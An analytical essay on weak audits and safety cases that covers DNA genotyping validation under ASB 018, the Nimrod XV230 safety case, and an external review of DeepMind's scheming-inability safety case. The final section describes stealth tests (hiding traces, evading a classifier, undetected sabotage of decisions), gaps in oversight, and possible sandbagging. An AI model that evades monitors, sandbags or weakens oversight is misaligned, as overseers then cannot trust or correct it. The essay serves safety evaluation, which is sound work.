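Forensic laboratories in the United States increasingly use software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, and some tell courts they tested it according to a published standard. The standard is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually known as ASB 018. It lets each laboratory decide what counts as a good result, whereas New York City's hiring law at least specifies the number an audit must report.

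### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun often picks up DNA from several people. At each location that laboratories examine on the chromosomes, a person has at most two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. Three or more alleles at a location therefore suggest a mixture, and working out by hand who contributed what can be impossible. Probabilistic genotyping software takes the profile of the mixture, the profile of a suspect and some settings that an analyst chooses, and produces a likelihood ratio:

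likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same evidence if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence in the mixture, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In the case of Hunter Anderson, Pennsylvania police swabbed a gun, and the state laboratory couldn't tell whether the DNA mixture from it included Anderson's. A program called TrueAllele then gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion.

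One of the most important settings is the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed. Suppose the evidence shows alleles A and B at one location, the suspect has both, and each makes up 10% of the alleles in the population. If one person left the DNA, an unknown person would fit with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. If two people left it, the suspect's companion must have only A and B alleles, which has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. Two unknown people would show exactly A and B with probability 0.2⁴ − 2 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0014, so the ratio falls to about 29. Over 20 such locations, the two estimates would lead to answers that differ by a factor of more than 70,000. (Real software is more complicated and can also use the strength of each allele's signal.)

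Underestimating the number of contributors can also clear a guilty person. If the evidence shows four alleles and the suspect has two copies of one of them, the suspect and one other person can't account for all four. An analyst who assumes two contributors would get a ratio of 0 in this simple model, even if the suspect was one of three contributors.

### Why courts look at the laboratory's tests

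Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory tests it on mixtures with known contributors. This internal validation study is meant partly to find the range of samples for which the software works well enough. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal courts excluded results in two cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's study had established. Courts can exclude results on this ground only if the study sets limits.

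Judges also ask whether recognised standards govern a method. In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023) treated TrueAllele's compliance with forensic standards as a reason to admit the evidence. Bove (2026) upheld that decision for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Neither judge relied on compliance alone. The government had also identified 42 validation studies, and five other programs had given ratios similar to TrueAllele's.

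The appeal also concerned human error, which is harder to assess than a precise error rate. The government's expert put the error rate at about one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's. Anderson's lawyers objected that this ignored mistakes by the people operating the software. Bove replied that analysts' discretion was "not a dealbreaker", partly because the defence could run tests to expose both human and technical errors. That is a reasonable argument for letting a jury hear the evidence. But one in 146 trillion is far too low a rate to measure by testing samples, and the chance of a serious human mistake is surely higher.

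### Five audits that could all pass

Jin and colleagues treat validation studies as audits and ask whether a study can comply with ASB 018 without achieving the standard's purpose. They found five reports in a public repository, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. The reports date from 2016 to 2024, total more than 280 pages, and all concern the program STRmix.

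The researchers first listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and turned most of these requirements into questions for assessing a report. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most lenient reading. For example, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of variability, and they accepted any test with at least two samples that captured one source of variability. On this reading, all five reports complied.

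They then coded the standard and its official factsheet, labelling passages by theme, to work out what the standard was meant to achieve at five stages of an audit. They coded the reports in the same way and looked for mismatches, then returned to the standard to see which wording had allowed them. They found gaps at every stage.

| Stage | Aim of the standard, as the researchers read it | Example of what the reports did |
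|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the people who use it | Two gave the software the true number of contributors in their main tests |
| Criteria | Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | Described good results as "high" or "close" without a threshold |
| Performance analysis | Test enough samples of many kinds | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person |
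| Judgement | Use failures to set limits on use | None ruled out any type of sample because of a failure |
| Communication | Let outsiders check the work | Gave vague descriptions of the samples |

The gap in scope matters because analysts often get the number of contributors wrong. In New York's 2021 study, which did use analysts' estimates, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software excluded some true contributors. The report claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory never tested this. It is another question of oversight adequacy, and the laboratory could have measured it by giving analysts the odd results without warning.

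In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly pointed to non-contributors in up to 1.3% of comparisons and wrongly pointed away from true contributors in up to 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, but it never stated what error rate would have been too high. Sample sizes also varied widely. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, and New York tested 40 in 2021. If a fault affected one in 20 such mixtures, a test of 17 would miss it about 42% of the time and a test of 40 about 13%.

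When the software went wrong, the reports seldom called it a failure. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's advised analysts to be cautious after several false negatives. Some laboratories decided to treat ratios near 1 as inconclusive, in one case anything from 0.001 to 1,000. That prevents weak results from misleading a jury, but it doesn't help when the software gives a very high ratio for the wrong person, which can happen when that person shares many alleles with a true contributor.

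### How the wording allowed the gaps

Under ASB 018, validation studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity (the ability to recognise true contributors), specificity (the ability to exclude everyone else) and precision. They must also "consider the effect" of estimating too many or too few contributors. A laboratory can meet the first requirement with tests that use the true number of contributors. It can meet the second with a separate test that changes the number and notes whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It can do both without finding out how often analysts' mistakes about the number lead to a wrong answer.

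AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018, 1st Ed., 2020*, says that validation should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the program is effective. This is the most important aim, but the standard's requirements omit it. The standard mentions "limitations" but doesn't define them or require a laboratory to state any.

As a result, laboratories have to meet the requirements that a reader can check against a document, such as keeping a record of each study, but can comply in name only with those that need judgement. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* gives a small example, listing the standard as only partly implemented from October 2023 to May 2025, with clauses on documentation and sign-off outstanding. A laboratory can tell when a document is missing, but it is much harder to tell when a laboratory has failed to "consider" something. Moreover,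 the laboratory's own technical leader approves the evidence of compliance.

A judge who learns that a study complied with ASB 018 may therefore know little more than that it covered the expected topics. Researchers use the term "audit washing" for an audit that gives false assurance about an inadequate system. Jin and colleagues argue that a weak standard worsens this problem by making a weak audit look respectable.

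The researchers' finding of compliance depends on their lenient reading, which they chose to see how much the wording permits. An accreditation body might be stricter. Only Maryland's report claims to comply, and three of the five predate the standard, so those three can't be evidence of how laboratories responded to it. The researchers also had to infer most of the aims. For example, they interpret one sentence about giving laboratories' customers confidence to mean that audits should use the customers' idea of acceptable performance, but that interpretation is debatable.

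Five reports are also a small sample. STRmix's developers say 91 US laboratories use it, so there are probably about 100 such reports. The five share much of their language, partly because the developers supply a template. Reports on other software might differ. A report may also leave out work the laboratory did. Some laboratories may put their limits in the protocols that analysts follow. The rulings in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* show that some validation studies do set limits. One of the researchers, Nathaniel Adams, testified for Anderson against TrueAllele, and another often appears as an expert witness. Their experience helps them spot weak tests, but it may also make them less sympathetic to the laboratories.

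### Why the drafters kept the standard flexible

The drafters knew about the problem. In the AAFS Standards Board's record of public comments, one person warned that laboratories could satisfy the draft with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board called the comment "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics. Others proposed specific requirements, such as tests on mixtures of DNA from relatives, who share more alleles than strangers do. The board refused, calling further requirements "overly proscriptive" (presumably meaning "prescriptive"). In reply to a similar comment, it pointed to a new clause on testing multiple hypotheses, but the published clause doesn't mention relatives.

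The board's better argument against a minimum number of samples was that a laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, get poor results and decide never to interpret such mixtures, in which case it wouldn't need to test more. But the same commenter had suggested, as an alternative, telling laboratories how to decide whether they had tested enough, and the published standard doesn't do this either.

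In a second round of comments, recorded in the AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018*, a commenter asked the board to require laboratories to test a range of contributor numbers. The board made the clause mandatory by changing "should" to "shall", but laboratories still only have to "consider" the effect.

These exchanges suggest that the drafters were protecting laboratories' discretion, which is a different explanation from legibility bias. Laboratories differ in their equipment and cases, and a rigid standard could make some run pointless tests. SWGDAM's draft *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, by a working group that includes many government laboratory scientists, also lets each laboratory decide which studies are relevant. If legibility bias plays a part, it is more likely to affect people who read a claim of compliance without reading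 the study.

Jin and colleagues warn that a standard designed to fit existing laboratory practice may simply legitimise that practice. They recommend that drafters check a standard against detailed aims for every stage of an audit. They say drafters should also specify who must do what, the minimum work required and the intermediate steps, such as writing down the range of samples the laboratory intends to analyse. They also recommend involving people other than the standard's users, especially defence lawyers, who have reason to look for weaknesses.

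These changes would not require every laboratory to use the same pass mark. A laboratory could choose its own maximum error rate, as long as it did so before the test and stopped using the software on samples for which the error rate exceeded that maximum. The AAFS Standards Board approved work on a revision in 2025, according to its *ASB Newsletter* (2025), so it has a chance to make these changes.

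### Which audits have consequences

Research on AI audits also suggests that a careful evaluation isn't enough. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, government, law firms, consultancies and companies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements and to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. The effects of academic audits and of consultancies' work for clients were often unclear.

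Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depends more on its target, its aims and the people it reaches than on the details of the evaluation. Audits with a specific target and specific demands tended to achieve more. The comparison between fields is loose because the researchers looked at two of the most prominent outlets for journalism but used a much broader academic sample. Consultancies' work may also have effects that clients keep private.

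DNA validation studies have an advantage over most AI audits because a judge can exclude a result that falls outside a study's limits. But the judge cannot do this if the study does not specify any limits, however many samples the laboratory tested.

Audit tools are also concentrated on a few stages of an audit. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 of them, including software, checklists and guides. Roughly 190 help auditors set or manage standards, and about 120 help them measure performance. Only about 45 help them discover harms, fewer than 15 support campaigning for change, and two help communicate the results. These counts don't prove that auditors neglect the later stages, since a journalist can publish a finding without special software.

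The researchers also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. Even with so many standards available, interviewees wanted ones that were more specific to the system under audit and covered more than fairness. One of their most frequent complaints was that they couldn't get the data they needed, and a better checklist won't solve that if the company refuses to give auditors access.

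## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

A weak DNA study or hiring audit rarely leads to harm that anyone can trace back to it, but the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, did. It classed a fire hazard as tolerable, and a fire of that kind later killed 14 people.

### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and everyone aboard died. The fire broke out 90 seconds after the aircraft refuelled in flight, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022).

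The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and the UK government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. The inquiry took about 20 months and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec. In the executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank, and ignited on a hot-air duct.

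He blames three design decisions. In about 1969, the original manufacturer fitted the Cross-Feed duct. The Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that this duct let the crew restart an engine in flight with hot air from another engine. British Aerospace added a second hot duct in about 1979, for a unit called the Supplementary Conditioning Pack, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

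Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment recovered from the site. BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave has no doubt that the ducts ignited the fire but is less certain where the fuel came from, since it could also have leaked from a coupling. This uncertainty matters little in judging the safety case, because each possible fuel source was dangerous only near a hot duct.

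### How Hazard H73 became "Tolerable"

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third and final one. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Its independence was more important because the project team both accepted BAE's work as the customer and wrote the final phase itself.

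BAE recorded the risk of a fire from the ducts as Hazard H73 but didn't properly assess it. BAE left the hazard "Open", with work still to do, and "Unclassified", with no risk category. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so they overlap, and between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one of these labels.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave says BAE deliberately concealed how many hazards it had not finished dealing with, including many marked only with a vague note that they needed further work. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ broke regulations by signing it off without reading any of the reports, and had sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting.

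The project team then categorised H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". George Baber, the team's leader, later told the inquest that the possibility of an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. He also said that with hindsight the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

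Of the four stages, examination failed first and most completely, and all three organisations let the hazard pass without a proper assessment. Documentation partly worked, since the hazard had a number and a careful reader of BAE's reports would probably have noticed that its assessment was unfinished. The project team had no proper assessment to weigh when it called the hazard "Tolerable", so that mistake also came from the failed examination, although it looks like an error of weighting. QinetiQ's decision to sign off was also wrong, and it broke rules that already existed.

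### Was the hazard hard to assess?

Haddon-Cave, whom Shankar and colleagues quote, says it would be "extremely unusual" for engineers to put an exposed ignition source beside a potential source of fuel without fire protection. Shankar and colleagues argue that the safety case drew attention away from the plain requirement that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the combustion chamber. An inspector could easily have seen that the Nimrod broke this requirement.

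The project team also had a warning in November 2004, when one of the hot ducts burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave calls this a missed "wake up call". It came while the safety case was still unfinished, almost two years before the loss of XV230.

The exact route the fuel took was harder to foresee. Haddon-Cave relied partly on new evidence to conclude that an overflow was the most likely source, so even a diligent assessor in 2004 might have missed it. But an assessor who didn't know the route could still have seen that a very hot duct was dangerous in a compartment where fuel could collect. The difficulty of assessing H73 is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to it, and Haddon-Cave gives several better ones.

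There was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare events. If fires of this kind happened once every ten years on average, the fleet would still have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of going 30 years without one. Thirty years without such a fire would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one fire a decade.

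Even that result is too generous, because the aircraft had changed. By 2004, the fleet had flown with all three design flaws for only about 15 years, so the same calculation over that period would rule out only rates above one fire every five years. The Nimrods were also being used more heavily than before because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Legibility bias may have played some part here. People relied on the Nimrod's thirty years of flying, which anyone could quote, instead of carrying out a hazard analysis. However, they might simply have trusted a familiar aircraft, and Haddon-Cave's summary doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

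Pressure to cut spending was another cause. In a chapter of the report called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave says the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. One former senior officer told him that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to be on top of their budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness. Baber said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave says these pressures partly explain the project team's failures but don't excuse them.

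The same chapter reports that in 1998 an airworthiness review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and poor morale, and said that shrinking resources and rising demands threatened safety. In notes of a meeting two months later, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". This may be the clearest sign of legibility bias in the Nimrod case, because overstretch is harder to measure than a 20% saving.

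Even if officials were right to discount crews' impressions, they had reason to investigate further. Instead, the ministry later dismantled parts of its own system for investigating, including full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had been responsible for the 1998 review. Self-interest could explain this just as well as legibility bias, since the warnings were awkward for anyone who had to make cuts.

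QinetiQ could have discovered that H73 was open just by reading the reports, without special access or new tests, so neither cost nor difficulty can excuse the poor independent checking. BAE's concealment made the discovery less likely, but one of the main reasons to have an independent adviser is to protect against a supplier's misleading account. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly.

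### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases". The name matters because someone asked for a safety case may assume the system is safe and collect documents to support that, instead of starting with what could go wrong, as a risk case requires.

The length of safety cases was also part of the problem. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave listed the failings of the old military safety cases, including bureaucratic length, obscure language, too little involvement of the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only the process. A reviewer can easily confirm that a very long safety case contains every section. Finding the one hazard that could destroy the aircraft takes much more effort, and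 the extra pages make it harder. A shorter document would have made this easier, but reviewers would still have had to read it.

Shankar and colleagues go further and suggest that engineers should choose designs whose safety is easy to argue for. They call an argument efficient if a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by checking individual steps, without testing the whole system. For the Nimrod, an efficient argument would have begun with the rule that hot parts must be physically and thermally isolated from fuel. This approach makes an important property easy to check, so reviewers no longer have to choose between what matters and what is legible. It works less well for hazards that nobody can state as a simple rule.

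The government acted on at least some of the report. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the Defence Secretary announced plans for a military aviation authority in December 2009. However, the new name didn't replace "safety case", which the Military Aviation Authority still uses in *MASSC*, its manual on safety cases for aircraft. The manual has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes an appendix on pitfalls in its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*.

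### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that better instructions would be enough. Her best-known objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that the regulator can also adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, instead of acting as their adversary.

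Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but agree that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever produce a safety case at the end of development. That idea is wrong in general, but the Nimrod's safety case was produced more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when admitting a serious flaw would have meant expensive changes to a fleet already in use.

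Other practitioners doubt that safety cases cause more bias than the alternatives. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias too. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), had seen companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aerospace certification and in safety case proceedings, and had noticed no systematic difference in how assessors approached them. This is one person's experience, and assessors in both systems could share the same bias.

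Confirmation bias fits one part of the Nimrod story well. People who already believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had little reason to look hard for hazards. It fits the rest less well. QinetiQ didn't read the reports at all and BAE concealed the open hazards, and neither is an example of confirmation bias.

Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite Haddon-Cave's findings. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reads his report as saying that reliance on safety cases did much to cause the loss of XV230, and warns of a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) emphasises his finding that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, and concludes that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively.

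Haddon-Cave called the military's safety case regime ineffective and wasteful, but his main complaint was that the Nimrod's safety case was badly done. He claimed that a good one would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, since the danger was visible and the ministry could have restricted in-flight refuelling while engineers dealt with the ducts, but it is still a judgement about something that never happened. There is also a risk in defending safety cases with the qualification "if people use them effectively", because if every safety case that misses a fatal hazard counts as misused, no accident could ever be evidence against the method.

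### Evidence on whether safety cases work

Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues treat the effectiveness of safety cases, and of most other safety activities, as an open question. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites work by Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli on why the evidence is inconclusive. One reason is that fields develop safety cases in very different ways, so a good result in one field may be only weak evidence about another.

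The rarity of accidents also makes the effect of safety cases hard to measure. Suppose safety cases halved the accident rate, which would be a very large effect. Researchers comparing two equally large groups of systems, one with safety cases and one without, would need about 70 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of significance. Few industries have that many comparable accidents, and the groups would probably differ in other ways.

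The remaining evidence is mostly case studies and professional opinion. Sujan (2016) reviewed practice in six UK industries and argued that healthcare might do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that a service is acceptably safe. This argument supports Haddon-Cave's similar idea of a risk case, but Sujan did not measure whether it works. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well.

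Researchers could learn more by testing reviewers on safety cases for old systems whose dangers are now known. They could remove any mention of what later went wrong and count how many of the dangers the reviewers find. Asking half the reviewers to confirm that the system is safe and the other half to find grounds for rejecting it would test Leveson's criticism directly. Such a study wouldn't show how many accidents safety cases prevent, but it could produce a useful answer without waiting for 70 accidents to happen.

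## The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Outsiders have begun to examine AI safety cases without waiting for a disaster, whereas the official inquiry examined the Nimrod's safety case only after 14 people had died. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assesses a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend.

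### An argument from inability

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm even if it had harmful goals, because it lacks the necessary abilities. This is called an inability argument, and it doesn't require showing that the model's goals are good.

The argument relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In outline, the argument is:

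1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore, it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The logic is valid and gives the case some protection against error. If the stealth tests were faulty, the situational awareness tests could still support the conclusion. But this protection depends on the first premise. If a model with mediocre stealth could do severe harm, showing that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth would not support the conclusion, and the whole case would rest on situational awareness.

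To support the stealth half of the first premise, Google DeepMind compares AI systems with employees. It says ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those people. So although the case is about what the model can do, it also depends on whether that oversight is adequate.

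### Sixteen tests

The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The table describes the stealth tests and gives the reviewers' opinion of each.

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | Value as evidence, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks | Do something subversive and hide the traces | Meaningful support for the case |
| Evading a classifier | Express prohibited content without a monitor detecting it | Meaningful support for the case |
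| Strategic rule-breaking | Break rules to its advantage during a long task | Limited support, since poor planning would give the same result |
| Oversight pattern | Exploit a pattern in how people oversee its work | Weak evidence against the case |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without being detected | Weak evidence against the case |

Gemini did poorly on the first two tests. But in the decision sabotage test, current models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers consider this more a test of persuasion than of stealth, but the result gives little reassurance about human oversight.

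Gemini also failed most of the situational awareness tests, but nine of the eleven are variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Most of the tests take place in a single session, whereas a model with memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks of ordinary work.

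### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, about four months of full-time work in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with the developer, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

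The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for safety-critical systems in general. It calls for arguments whose conclusions follow strictly from their premises, so that any gap appears as an unsupported premise. Authors must also search systematically for defeaters and record what they did about each one. A defeater may contradict a claim or show that the evidence doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Authors can also write a counter-case, an organised argument for the opposite of the main conclusion.

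Under Assurance 2.0, evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

weight of evidence = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

One test result can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that lacks the skills in a test would fail it with probability 0.9, and a model that has them would fail with probability 0.3. A failure then has a weight of (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5 for the claim that the model lacks those skills. Now suppose a model that could scheme in a real deployment, with the help of tools and memory, would fail the test with probability 0.6, and one that couldn't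 would fail with probability 0.9. For the claim that the model couldn't scheme in deployment, the weight is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2. Someone who gave both claims a 50% chance before the test should give the narrow one 75% and the broad one 60% after a failure.

The reviewers' judgements follow this pattern. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They didn't assign probabilities, because these would be very subjective and the tests overlap. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found doing so a useful discipline, but said the results weren't directly useful.

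A weak step matters a great deal in an argument that needs every step. An earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), examined a fragment of a cybersecurity case with seven independent components. Being 95% confident in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

### The premise about oversight

The reviewers could evaluate the tests, but they had less to evaluate for the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Google DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" in support of this claim, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples for it, only the short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

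The paper also leaves out who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, how quickly anyone could intervene, and how they would shut the model down. The case covers "internal deployment", but the paper doesn't specify whether that means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers sketched a plausible deployed system with eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but the tests mainly examined the language model.

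Oversight that works well on employees may work less well on AI systems. They act faster than people and can produce more than anyone could realistically check. Many copies of a model can also fail in the same way at once. Human reviewers may trust a system too readily or stop paying attention after too many alerts. If AI helps to write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight meant to catch its successors.

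Google DeepMind's case has sixteen tests of ability and one paragraph about oversight, an imbalance like the one in the hospital vendor's file. Legibility bias would produce this imbalance, but there are other possible explanations. The paper is mainly about the tests, as its title suggests, and researchers naturally write most about what they have built. Google DeepMind may also have a fuller account of its oversight that it keeps private, though the reviewers say a developer that does this should at least state that the evidence exists.

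### Do the counterexamples fit?

The reviewers challenged the premise about oversight by looking for people who had caused severe harm despite ordinary controls. Their main examples are two software failures, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

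Knight Capital doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage does. Google DeepMind's safety case doesn't define severe harm, but another of the company's papers describes it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It is debatable whether a computer outage meets that description, which supports the reviewers' complaint that the company should have set a threshold.

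Both failures were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's paragraph is about sabotage. They show that a harmful change can get past ordinary controls, and a saboteur's change might too. But companies make enormous numbers of changes, and an accident requires only one of them to go badly wrong. A saboteur has to find such a change deliberately, without being exposed by failed attempts. The CrowdStrike failure is therefore evidence against the premise as worded, but weaker evidence that a clumsy saboteur would succeed.

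The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a better example. It lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because a trader had hidden huge unauthorised bets. The trader presumably wanted to make money rather than harm the bank, but the concealment was deliberate and the loss was well above $1 billion. Google DeepMind could reply that the trader was exceptionally good at deception. In that case, "top human-level stealth" would have to include what one bank employee managed, and the company would need to show that its tests use that level of stealth as their threshold.

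### Three counter-cases

The reviewers developed their main objections into three counter-cases, which concern the tests, human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the organisation. These are more modest than the counter-cases Bloomfield and Rushby describe, because the reviewers argue that Google DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

One objection in the counter-case about tests is that Gemini may have sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately did badly on a test. The reviewers have no evidence that it did, but Google DeepMind acknowledged the possibility and didn't rule it out. The reviewers also argue that no set of behavioural tests could be enough on its own. Where a failure could cause severe harm, they say, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone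 would take about three billion trials without a failure. That is a good argument against relying only on tests, but it applies to every frontier model and is little evidence about the quality of these sixteen tests.

The counter-case about the organisation is that test results don't show whether a company controls changes to its models, protects its testing software from interference, or lets safety staff overrule commercial staff. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence of these things in addition to product tests. They are hard to assess, but companies in other industries evidently manage to document them.

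### What can be said for Google DeepMind

The reviewers praise the case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and the company's decision to release the tests publicly. They describe the gaps as typical of the field. A company that published only a reassuring sentence would have given them much less to criticise, and the reviewers worry that reviews like theirs could discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

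The safety case may also have been only research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, where a missing list of hazards is a serious fault, though it would be an ordinary omission in a research paper. The public record is ambiguous, because the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case but a later version of the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If nobody used the case to approve a deployment, nobody accepted its oversight premise without scrutiny. The case was also meant to cover only immediate successors within four months, so it had probably lapsed before the review appeared.

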